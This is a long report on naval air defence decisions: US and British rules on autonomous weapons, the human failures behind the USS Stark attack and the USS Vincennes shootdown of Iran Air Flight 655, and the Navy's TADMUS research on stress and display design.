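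Public accounts suggest that people approved shots of the longer-range missiles that Aegis controls. The *Mason*'s commander spoke of how few seconds a captain had to decide about a ballistic missile, which implies that the captain did decide. On the *Gettysburg*, too, a person decided to fire. These examples can't show what other ships did, or what the same ships did on other nights.

Navies have good reason to keep their settings secret. An attacker who knew the conditions in a doctrine statement could fly just outside them, or send decoys that met them to make the ship waste its missiles.

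The Houthis also attacked with slow drones, which are harder to describe in a doctrine statement. A statement broad enough to match a drone flying at 50 metres per second would also match many helicopters and light aircraft. But a drone at that speed takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres, so a person has time to look at it. Fast sea-skimming missiles are easier to describe and leave much less time, so they are better suited to automatic engagement.

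### What the US directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

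Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says it doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though many people think it does. The drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop." On this reading, a commander who makes an informed decision to use a weapon, knowing what it will do, can satisfy the directive even if nobody approves the individual target.

People within the armed forces share the misunderstanding. Montgomery, discussing the 2012 version, took the policy to require a design with a person in or on the loop, and complained that nobody had defined the "appropriate" level of judgment. Horowitz treats this flexibility as a strength because a gun that stops missiles and a robot tank need different kinds of supervision. But it also means that two officers can read the same sentence and disagree about whether a particular setting complies.

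An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or type of target.

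In the earlier example, if the TAO selects the enemy missile and Aegis then calculates when to fire, the engagement is semi-autonomous. If Aegis fires because the missile matched the doctrine statement, the engagement is autonomous. The captain's approval of the statement doesn't count as selecting a target, although it may count as human judgment over the use of force.

### The senior review and the exemption for ships

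Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

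Ships' defences are largely exempt from the senior review. An autonomous weapon doesn't need it if operators supervise the weapon, it selects and engages "materiel" targets, and its purpose is local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on a crewed platform. A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defenders can handle at once. The defending system may be aboard the ship or linked to it by a network. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vessels on operations.

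Phalanx and an automatic Aegis mode that engages incoming missiles both fit this description well. A mode that hunted for enemy patrol boats along a coast wouldn't fit, because it would be attacking rather than defending. Crewed aircraft are harder to classify, because an aircraft is presumably a materiel target, but shooting at it may kill the people inside. Commanders need specific approval to use a system in a way that falls outside the exemption.

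The exemption removes only the extra review. The weapon must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and the navy must certify that its operators have the necessary training. The console must clearly show what the system will do and what the operator has to do, and give clear steps for turning functions on and off.

Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that navies have used such systems for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. This argument is persuasive for a gun aimed at missiles a mile away, but less so for a long-range missile system that shares airspace with airliners and friendly jets.

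The directive's definition of operator supervision requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for doing so. In the case of the friendly jet, the crew had a working control for stopping the shot and ten seconds to use it. A designer could reasonably say that this meets the definition, while an operator could just as reasonably say that it gave the crew no real chance to save the pilot.

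### Revisions and bills in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so parts of the 2023 text may have changed.

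Some critics want the new version to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the software that directs them increasingly chooses the targets. It proposes including that software explicitly. This would clarify an Aegis ship's position without changing it much, because the software that applies the doctrine statements is already part of the weapon system. The change would matter more for a command network that assigned targets to many ships.

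AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists a section of the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to congressional committees, with the reasons and the expected duration. The requirement doesn't apply to the exempt ship defences, because they need no waiver.

The proposed 2027 defence act would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft a Senate committee approved in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law. Systems would need ways for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. That could be the most useful part for a navy, because when a doctrine statement almost causes the system to fire at a friendly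 jet, there is no wreckage to investigate. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

### Britain and the UN talks

British policy uses similarly flexible language. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". It also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, so the government evidently doesn't regard a supervised gun with an automatic mode as fully autonomous. Under the American definition, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon when it is in that mode.

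Such differences make international talks harder. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including one that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding, and because the talks work by consensus, a few governments can block stricter rules. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

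Many proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave room for ships to defend themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use. A Phalanx gun that an operator switches to automatic for a few minutes, against missiles close to the ship, could probably operate within those limits. A doctrine statement that stayed in force all day over a busy strait would be much harder to justify.

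## What went wrong on USS Stark and USS Vincennes?

The two best-known American failures in naval air defence both resulted from human decisions, and no weapon fired automatically in either. In May 1987, in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the frigate *Stark* mistook an attacking aircraft for a harmless one. Less than fourteen months later, also in the Gulf, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacker. Both crews could have identified the aircraft correctly from data on their consoles.

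### The attack on the Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the *Stark* was patrolling international waters in the central Persian Gulf. A US radar plane was following an Iraqi aircraft flying south, and another ship relayed the track to the *Stark*. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with his opinions blacked out. According to its findings, Captain Glenn Brindel stopped in the CIC at about 20:15 and told the TAO, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the aircraft closely.

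At 20:55 Brindel asked from the bridge why the ship's own radar wasn't showing the aircraft. An operator changed the radar's range setting and soon found it 70 miles away (miles in this section are nautical). Brindel then went to his cabin, and nobody told him that the ship now had the aircraft on radar.

At 21:02 an operator told Moncrief that the aircraft would pass within four miles. A minute later, when it was 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief said, "No, wait." At 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship from about 32 miles, and nobody in the room noticed. Moncrief saw the turn two minutes later, at about the time the pilot fired the first of two Exocet missiles. He had someone call the captain, ordered a warning and sent an officer to the weapons control console. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds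 later.

The attack on USS Stark killed 37 people and wounded 21 (Crane, 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*). Sharp identified the attacker as a Mirage fighter, while The National Interest's *USS Stark* calls it a business jet. The crew believed throughout that it was a Mirage, so the disagreement matters little when judging what they did.

### Why the Stark did not defend itself

Moncrief had about four minutes after the aircraft turned, far more than the 25 seconds in the earlier time budget for a sea-skimming missile. He lost the first two minutes because nobody saw the turn, and the ship needed more than the remaining two to get ready.

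Nobody was operating the weapons control console. When an officer went to man it, the executive officer was sitting in the chair and had to get up. The technician who operated the Phalanx gun and one of the fire-control radars had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling Moncrief. Phalanx stayed in standby throughout, and a sailor armed the decoy launchers only in the last minute or so. A lookout saw a missile coming and reported it, but the report got no further than a telephone operator in the CIC. Brindel thought the ship's alert level was Condition III Yellow, while Moncrief thought it was the more relaxed Condition III White.

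The executive officer could have overruled or relieved Moncrief. He came in at 21:04 to discuss administrative matters, saw that Moncrief was busy, and waited nearby for five minutes without finding out what was happening.

The crew of the destroyer *Coontz* had handled a similar approach by an Iraqi Mirage very differently three days earlier. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, they asked the aircraft to identify itself at 39 miles, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. None of these steps would have harmed an innocent aircraft, and the Mirage never turned towards the ship.

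Moncrief's expectation was reasonable. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The United States was also close to siding with Iraq, and American crews were wary of shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake. All this gave the crew reason not to shoot, but it was a poor reason not to send a radio message, which would have done no harm and might have made the pilot realise what the target was.

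Sharp concluded that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the CIC team's readiness for air attack "had disintegrated", according to the unclassified version of his report quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute. He also judged that the rules of engagement had allowed the ship to defend itself before being hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the investigators charged Brindel with "laxness", and the Navy allowed him and Moncrief to resign without courts-martial.

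Sharp believed that the ship's weapons could have stopped the attack if the crew had used them properly, but this is harder to establish than the crew's failure to use them. The Phalanx gun had an intermittent fault, and the crew had not test-fired it since March. The missiles also came from near the edge of the gun's coverage, although turning the ship would have solved that problem. The operator of the receiver that detects hostile radars had switched off its audible missile alarm because it sounded too often. It is unclear whether the receiver detected the missiles.

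### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The main source on the Vincennes disaster is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments that sometimes conflict with each other. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare the crew's memories with what Aegis had recorded. All times below are in GMT.

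On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:15 the crew of the *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported that one of the boats had fired on them. Captain William Rogers took the cruiser towards the boats at high speed with the frigate *Elmer Montgomery*, and the *Vincennes* opened fire at 06:43. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civil and military aircraft.

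| Time | Recorded distance and height | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 ft | Radar detects the aircraft, and the crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule and finds no match |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 ft | The crew sends the first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The crew sends the first warning on a civil frequency; the identification supervisor announces an F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
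| 06:51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 ft | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | The frigate *Sides* sends a last warning; reports of a descent begin |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key five seconds into the minute |

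Two missiles hit the airliner at 06:54:43, when it was eight miles away at 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard died. Its recorded height had risen from takeoff until the missiles hit.

The Vincennes crew labeled Flight 655 "assumed enemy" under a regional instruction that applied to every track from Iran. The label "F-14" came from an IFF reply. The identification supervisor saw a military code that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s and announced it to the room. Flight 655 never sent that code, and Aegis recorded only a civil code from the aircraft.

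Fogarty traced the mistake to a separate IFF box at the supervisor's console. When the supervisor selected a track, the box accepted replies from that track's position, but the area it covered did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor left the airliner's track selected for almost 90 seconds, so the box was still picking up replies from near the runway when the airliner was miles from the airport. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals unusually far.

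Several people also believed that the ship's signals intelligence team had reported an F-14, but the team denied doing so. If those people were mistaken, there was only one report of an F-14, although there seemed to be two independent ones.

The schedule check failed even though Iran Air had listed the flight for 09:50 local time. The flight left 27 minutes late. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), then director of the Navy's history office, attributes the failure to the delay, the darkness in the room and confusion over time zones. A late departure should still have been an obvious possibility, because the next civilian flight was not due to leave until 12:40.

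The warnings had little chance of reaching the pilot. By Cox's count, the ship sent seven on the military distress frequency, which airliners don't normally monitor, and three on the civil one. They identified the aircraft by details such as "course 206, speed 316", so even a pilot who heard them might not have known which aircraft they meant. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't monitoring the civil distress frequency either, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of controllers. The *Sides* aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft as a further warning, but airliners don't normally carry equipment to detect it.

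Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, reported that it was descending. He repeated his warnings in every gap on the voice circuit and was shouting by the end. Three others supported the claim, though Crowe doubted they had reached it independently. Several witnesses later remembered a height of 7,800 feet. Aegis did record the aircraft at about that height, but this was 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

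### What the Sides concluded

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and was not in the gunfight. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, could see that the aircraft was climbing and was not emitting fighter radar signals. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner.

Fogarty's account is more limited. Carlson remembered judging that the aircraft was no threat, because of how far from the *Sides* it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent. Those reasons would also apply to a real F-14. Carlson also had an easier decision than Rogers, since the aircraft was flying towards the *Vincennes*.

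Some of Carlson's crew identified the flight correctly. They read its civil code, saw it climbing and called it a "Haj flight", their name for the regular airliner. They remembered telling the TAO of the *Sides*, who did not remember hearing it. According to Cox, Carlson didn't send his own assessment to Rogers because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture.

### The old track number

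The *Vincennes*'s computer first gave the airliner track number 4474. When the *Sides* reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, the computer correctly matched the two reports and adopted 4131. The number 4474 soon belonged to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. Fogarty found no track crossover, but he meant only that two aircraft did not carry the number 4131 at once. People could still have used the old number, 4474, by mistake.

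The evidence for this is mixed. At 06:52 an operator on the *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, and its recorded speed was 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered their target flying at about 445 to 450 knots, although the airliner's speed was about 380. But Fogarty's timeline doesn't show Rogers asking about 4474, and the petty officer who reported the descent remembered the change to 4131. Someone had also dropped 4474 from the system before the reports of a descent began. The old number may explain the wrong speed, but it is a weaker explanation for those reports.

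### Stress and scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of one account of events unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Once the petty officer believed that an F-14 was attacking, he would have expected it to dive next.

The errors do fit this pattern. The crew wrongly believed that the aircraft was a fighter, that it had left its route and that it was descending, and they overestimated its speed. Each of these mistakes made the aircraft seem more dangerous, whereas random slips would probably have sometimes made it seem less so.

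Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the reports of a descent. The petty officer may have called out only the distance, which was falling through 11, 10 and 9 miles, and listeners may have taken the numbers for thousands of feet. Or he may have mixed up the distance and altitude on his console. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and could not settle the matter. Scenario fulfillment is easy to apply to almost any wrong report after the event, and not everyone on the ship was fixed on the expected scenario. At 06:51 one officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

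The team was under great stress. After one gun jammed, the TAO put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and equipment fell from the consoles. The tapes show the effects on the team. The missile system supervisor pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, because the anti-air warfare coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons and didn't complete the authorisation.

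The *Vincennes* investigation recommended more research on stress, and the Navy's TADMUS programme followed. But stress can't fully explain failures like these, because the *Stark*'s crew also saw what they expected to see, and they had been calm until the last two minutes.

### Communication on the Vincennes

Rogers had reorganised the CIC for the Persian Gulf. The TAO handled the surface fight, and a separate officer advised Rogers on air defence. The adviser also had to report to headquarters by radio, which Fogarty thought left less opportunity to assess the aircraft independently. A less experienced officer took over as anti-air warfare coordinator. The medical team thought the petty officer saw this coordinator as a weak leader and began to lead the air-defence team himself.

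The voice circuit that connected them was meant for a few senior people, but many others had joined it. It became so overloaded that the crew had to switch to another.

Crist was especially critical of the adviser for passing on the report of a descent without checking it, although the correct altitude was on a console directly in front of the adviser. The adviser said of the people who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

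Poor communication is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for how one wrong identification and one wrong report reached the captain unchallenged, though not for the false IFF reply. It also fits what happened on the other ships. On the *Stark*, the lookout's warning never reached the TAO, and on the *Sides*, the correct identification apparently reached only a few members of the crew.

### The displays and the verdict on Aegis

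Rogers and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, which showed each track's position, course and identity. The screens could not show changes in altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a smaller console display, wait, and read it again.

An operator had also labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, so the mistaken identity was much easier to see than the height that might have raised doubts about it. The adviser's screen showed the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line. The airliner was about three miles from the true centre, well inside the route, but Rogers counted its distance from the line as a sign of danger.

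Fogarty called the performance of Aegis "excellent", and the tapes support this for the radar and computers. The crew had set Aegis to alert them to certain kinds of threatening track, and no alert went off during the engagement. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

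The official recommendations give a critic grounds to challenge this verdict. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to find a way to make the IFF box follow the selected aircraft, and to find out why the voice circuit had degraded. Crowe wanted a display showing whether a track was ascending or descending, and more "human engineering" to help with fast decisions. If Aegis is meant to help a captain decide, its displays are part of the system, and they served that purpose badly.

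Better displays might not have saved the airliner, since the adviser had the correct altitude close by and didn't look at it. But the word "ascending" in large type beside the track would have been visible to everyone who heard the report of a descent, and any of them could have objected.

### Was the captain too aggressive?

According to Cox, Rogers had a reputation for handling the ship aggressively and had repeatedly asked for a more active role. That morning he moved the *Vincennes* 50 miles from its assigned station, and the squadron commander countermanded the move. After the shots near the helicopter, Rogers turned back towards the gunboats and entered Iranian waters. The admiral who approved the attack on the boats didn't know the ship was there.

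Cox thinks the boats' short burst of fire was probably a warning to the helicopter. He reports that others in the Navy, including captains of nearby ships, blamed Rogers for creating the danger. Crowe told a press conference soon afterwards that the *Vincennes* had been in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong.

The U.S. Department of Defense report defends the surface action. Two boats had turned towards the American ships, and the rules allowed a captain to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they still posed an imminent threat. Before giving permission to fire, the task force commander asked whether the boats were leaving, and the *Vincennes* replied that they were closing in.

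Even if Rogers acted within the rules, the criticism has merit. By seeking out the boats, he put his crew into a gunfight near a civil air route. The fight divided his attention and made an aircraft from Bandar Abbas look like part of the same attack. A more cautious captain might never have had to decide whether to fire. But Rogers's aggressiveness doesn't explain the false IFF reply or the wrong height, and he waited when, at 20 miles, the adviser asked to fire.

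### The captain's defence

Much of what Rogers believed was true. The aircraft had left an airfield that the Iranian military used, was flying towards his ship and had not answered repeated warnings. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was positioned to guide an attack. In April, Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with American ships in the same area. F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas in late June, and on each of the two previous days an F-14 patrol had begun at 07:00, so a fighter taking off at 06:47 would not have been unusual.

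Rogers also had little time. Fogarty calculated that Rogers made the decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, while most of his attention was on the boats. Crowe concluded that, given what Rogers believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". Fogarty found no negligence, and the Navy later gave Rogers a Legion of Merit.

Several of Rogers's reasons, however, depended on the same mistake. His reasons included the military code, the recent arrival of F-14s, and their ability to attack ships and to fly with their radar off. The last three mattered only if the aircraft was an F-14, and the main evidence for that was one brief IFF reply. The base rate also favoured an airliner, as the report lists ten civilian flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, compared with roughly one F-14 patrol a day in the previous week. The gunfight made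 a military flight more likely than usual, but nobody could say by how much.

The danger of waiting was real but uncertain. Rogers feared Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles, but a pilot using one has to keep the target in sight, and the estimated visibility three hours earlier had been 8 to 10 miles. To drop bombs, an F-14 would have had to come within about two miles. At 380 knots, an aircraft needs about 76 seconds to fly from 10 miles away to two. Rogers could not safely have used all of that time, because his own missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, but checking the aircraft's height would have taken only a few seconds.

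Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the check would have mattered. Crist thought that the last report, of a rapid descent towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, after the ship had announced its intention to fire. But Rogers had held fire at 20 miles, although he believed that the aircraft was an F-14. The shrinking distance, the reported dive, or both may have changed his mind. Rogers said that the height was one piece of information among many.

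### How the Stark affected the Vincennes

Fogarty listed "the Stark incident" among the main grounds for Rogers's decision. After that attack, the Navy had revised the rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them, and had warned airlines to monitor the distress frequencies. But the regional orders that applied to the *Stark* had already said that the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack", which was one of their strongest sentences. The rules changed less than what captains could expect to happen if they held fire. Every captain in the Gulf now knew that hesitation had killed 37 sailors and ended two officers' careers.

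It is hard to say how strongly this influenced Rogers. Carlson also knew about the *Stark* but did not fire. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft, and shot down none of the aircraft they challenged.

Those 150 challenges are also a reason not to use the two disasters to estimate how often people get these decisions wrong. Writers study the *Stark* and the *Vincennes* because those encounters ended badly. Few people remember the crews of the *Coontz* and the *Sides*, who faced similar contacts and made better decisions.

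The two incidents show that trained officers can go on believing that a hostile aircraft is harmless, or that a harmless one is hostile, while their own consoles display evidence against it. Making crews readier to shoot, as the Navy did after the *Stark*, makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Noticing the Iraqi aircraft's turn, or reading the airliner's height, would have improved the decision without increasing the risk of the opposite error.

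The *Stark* case supports automation more strongly than the *Vincennes* case. An automatic Phalanx might have saved lives on the *Stark*. On the *Vincennes*, the result would have depended on the doctrine statement. A statement that tested for a steady climb or a civil IFF code might have spared Flight 655, but one that relied on the track's assigned identity would have used the same false label as the crew.

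## What does stress do to tactical decisions, and can better displays help?

After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, a panel of psychologists told Congress that "predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress" had contributed to the mistake. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) quotes this testimony in its account of the Navy's TADMUS programme. In that programme, a laboratory in San Diego studied officers' decisions and designed displays, while a training centre in Orlando studied the effects of stress and how to prepare people for it.

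The programme's name is slightly misleading. Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, explained that it aimed "to aid decision making in situations that happen to be stressful", although people sometimes thought its aim was to reduce stress. Fear, fatigue or having too many tracks to follow might each cause a TAO to miss a climbing aircraft, but a better display mainly helps when there are too many tracks.

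### How stress affects judgment

The effects of workload are the best supported, and they don't depend on fear. A TAO who had to work out a contact's altitude trend from two readings, as on the *Vincennes*, might look at three other contacts between the first and the second. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that about twelve variables bear on a contact's identity and intent, so four contacts involve 48 values, many of them changing, which is more than anyone can keep in mind.

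Attention has similar limits. People who must watch for even two simple signals at once detect them less reliably or more slowly. A TAO who is interrupted by another contact halfway through a procedure may never finish it.

A 2016 review by Grant Shields and colleagues, which pooled many laboratory experiments, found that acute stress impairs working memory and makes people less able to shift between ways of thinking. Most such experiments use civilians and mild stressors such as public speaking, so the size of the effect on an experienced officer is uncertain.

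Physical threat can also change what people decide. In an experiment that Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues published in 2012, 36 police officers decided whether to fire at suspects on a video screen. When a device could shoot small plastic bullets back at them, the officers fired at more of the suspects who were surrendering. Firing on people who posed no threat is the same kind of error as the *Vincennes* shootdown, but a TAO can't see the attacker and has more time, so the result may not apply to TAOs.

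Fatigue affects alertness more than it affects anything else. Harris Lieberman and colleagues tested 68 US Navy SEAL trainees after about three days of almost no sleep and found slower reactions and poorer vigilance and learning. The trainees were also cold and exhausted, so lack of sleep was not the only cause. In the CIC, fatigue is probably most dangerous during a quiet watch, when someone has to notice one aircraft turning after hours of inactivity.

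How stress affects the way people weigh evidence is less certain. Ambiguity does make the work harder. Hutchins and colleagues give altitude as an example. Crews usually treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many aircraft fly in between, and the crew then has to combine altitude with other clues. Under time pressure, people may look at fewer clues and stop once they have an answer. This fits observations from fleet exercises. *Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions* reports that commanders with unreliable information often decided late and ignored other sources that could have helped.

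Bias can occur without stress. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe a study by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath in which personnel trained in air defence favoured evidence that confirmed their first view and gave too much weight to examples that came easily to mind. Danger and haste plausibly make both habits worse in a real CIC, but there is much less evidence for that than there is about memory.

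### Two accounts of how experts decide

TADMUS began as some psychologists were moving out of the laboratory to study firefighters, pilots and other experienced people at work. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collected much of this research, known as naturalistic decision making. One chapter argues that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for most human decisions. The earlier formula for a firing threshold belongs to that classical tradition. A navy can use it alongside the naturalistic research, because the formula tests whether a decision was sensible, while the research describes how people reach decisions.

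In recognition-primed decision making, an officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern. The match gives the officer a goal, cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, and an action that has worked before. In a simple case the officer takes that action immediately, but in a harder one the officer first imagines carrying it out, and changes or drops it if something seems likely to go wrong. The officer considers one option at a time and takes the first that seems good enough.

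In explanation-based reasoning, the officer builds a story that explains the evidence and then chooses the action that fits the story. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed this account by studying jurors. They proposed that people trust a story more if it covers all the evidence, is coherent, fits one of the available verdicts well, and is the only plausible story.

Kaempf, Wolf and Miller looked for both methods in 14 real incidents involving Aegis commanders. Hutchins and colleagues report that the study identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgments about what was happening. The commanders reached 87% of those judgments by matching features and 13% by building a story. The other 80 decisions were about what to do. Twenty of them were meant to settle the incident, and the rest were meant to get information, manage resources or put the ship in a better position. Commanders compared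 several options in about 5% of these 80 decisions.

These figures on how often officers used each method support the claim that experienced officers mostly rely on recognition, but they don't show how often each method gave the right answer.

### One aircraft, two methods

The first scenario in Riffenburgh's plan shows how each method can fail. A cruiser is escorting the command ship *La Salle* in the Persian Gulf. An aircraft appears from behind Iran's mountains at 8,000 feet, flying an erratic course that will take it within about five miles of the *La Salle*. It doesn't answer challenges. The crew then intercepts a distress call in which the pilot claims to be an Iraqi escaping from internment in Iran. The claim could be true, because Iraq had sent more than a hundred aircraft to Iran during the 1991 Gulf War. Riffenburgh marks the last moment to react at 32 nautical miles, when the aircraft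 has descended to 5,000 feet and is flying towards the *La Salle* at 400 knots. It would arrive in a little under five minutes.

A TAO who relies on recognition might see a silent aircraft that is descending and closing, and match it to an attack. That match gives the TAO a goal (protect the *La Salle*), a cue to watch for (a targeting radar) and an action (warn the aircraft and prepare to fire). Another TAO, who remembers the Iraqi flights to Iran, might match the same aircraft to a defector and send a fighter to escort it. Both decide quickly, and past experience determines what each one chooses. Months of harmless Iraqi flights had likewise given the *Stark*'s crew the wrong pattern.

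Recognition has a safeguard. If the TAO expects a targeting radar and none appears, the TAO should begin to doubt the match. But the TAO has to remember to look for the radar and notice its absence, which is hard while following several other contacts. The distress call doesn't fit the attack pattern either, but a hurried TAO may leave it out of the assessment.

A TAO who builds stories has to account for the call, but can do so in two ways:

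| Evidence | The pilot is defecting | The pilot is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic course | The pilot is lost or avoiding Iranian fighters | The pilot wants to look harmless |
| No answer to challenges | The pilot is on another frequency or doesn't understand | The pilot is ignoring them |
| Distress call | The claim is true | The call is a trick |
| Descent towards the *La Salle* | The pilot is short of fuel and wants to be near a ship | The pilot is preparing to attack |

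Both stories cover all the facts, so by Pennington and Hastie's tests the TAO should not be very confident in either. But someone who thinks of one story first may never build the other. They can make each awkward fact fit by adding one more assumption, and the story can then feel stronger because it explains that fact. The TAO has less than five minutes to notice this, compared with days for jurors.

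The most useful step is to look for evidence that would differ between the two stories. The TAO could use the distress frequency to tell the pilot to turn away and lower the landing gear. A defector who heard the order would have strong reason to obey. Failure to comply would be weaker evidence, because the pilot may not have heard. A fighter could also fly close enough to see whether the aircraft is carrying a missile.

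Riffenburgh planned to score such decisions by asking experienced officers to agree on a value for each interpretation and action. In an invented example, the best interpretation earns 10 points and the worst loses 20. The scoring was meant to establish what trained officers typically decide, rather than what is right. This standard is practical, but a team would earn points for making the same mistakes as the experts.

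### The baseline experiments

*Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes how researchers at the San Diego laboratory adapted an existing anti-submarine trainer to simulate a CIC for experiments. Six networked personal computers imitated the consoles of the captain, the TAO and four supporting positions on an Aegis cruiser. The simulation could include 150 moving ships and aircraft, and a controller in another room changed events in response to the team's actions.

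The researchers varied workload by changing the number of background contacts, contacts of interest and critical contacts. They created ambiguity by setting the scenarios in crowded waters, among countries that might change sides and used some of the same equipment as the Americans. Many scenarios ended with the suspicious aircraft flying away, as often happens at sea. Afterwards the captain and the TAO rated the mental effort, time pressure and frustration they felt.

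In the pilot sessions by Hutchins and Kowalski, more than half the losses of the tactical picture occurred in one of the five scenarios, so a scenario's design can strongly affect which errors appear. The supporting team members also varied so much that the researchers replaced them with trained role-players. This made the later experiments easier to compare, but it removed some of the problem the experiments were meant to study. On the *Vincennes*, the false identification and the reports of a descent both came from people in those positions.

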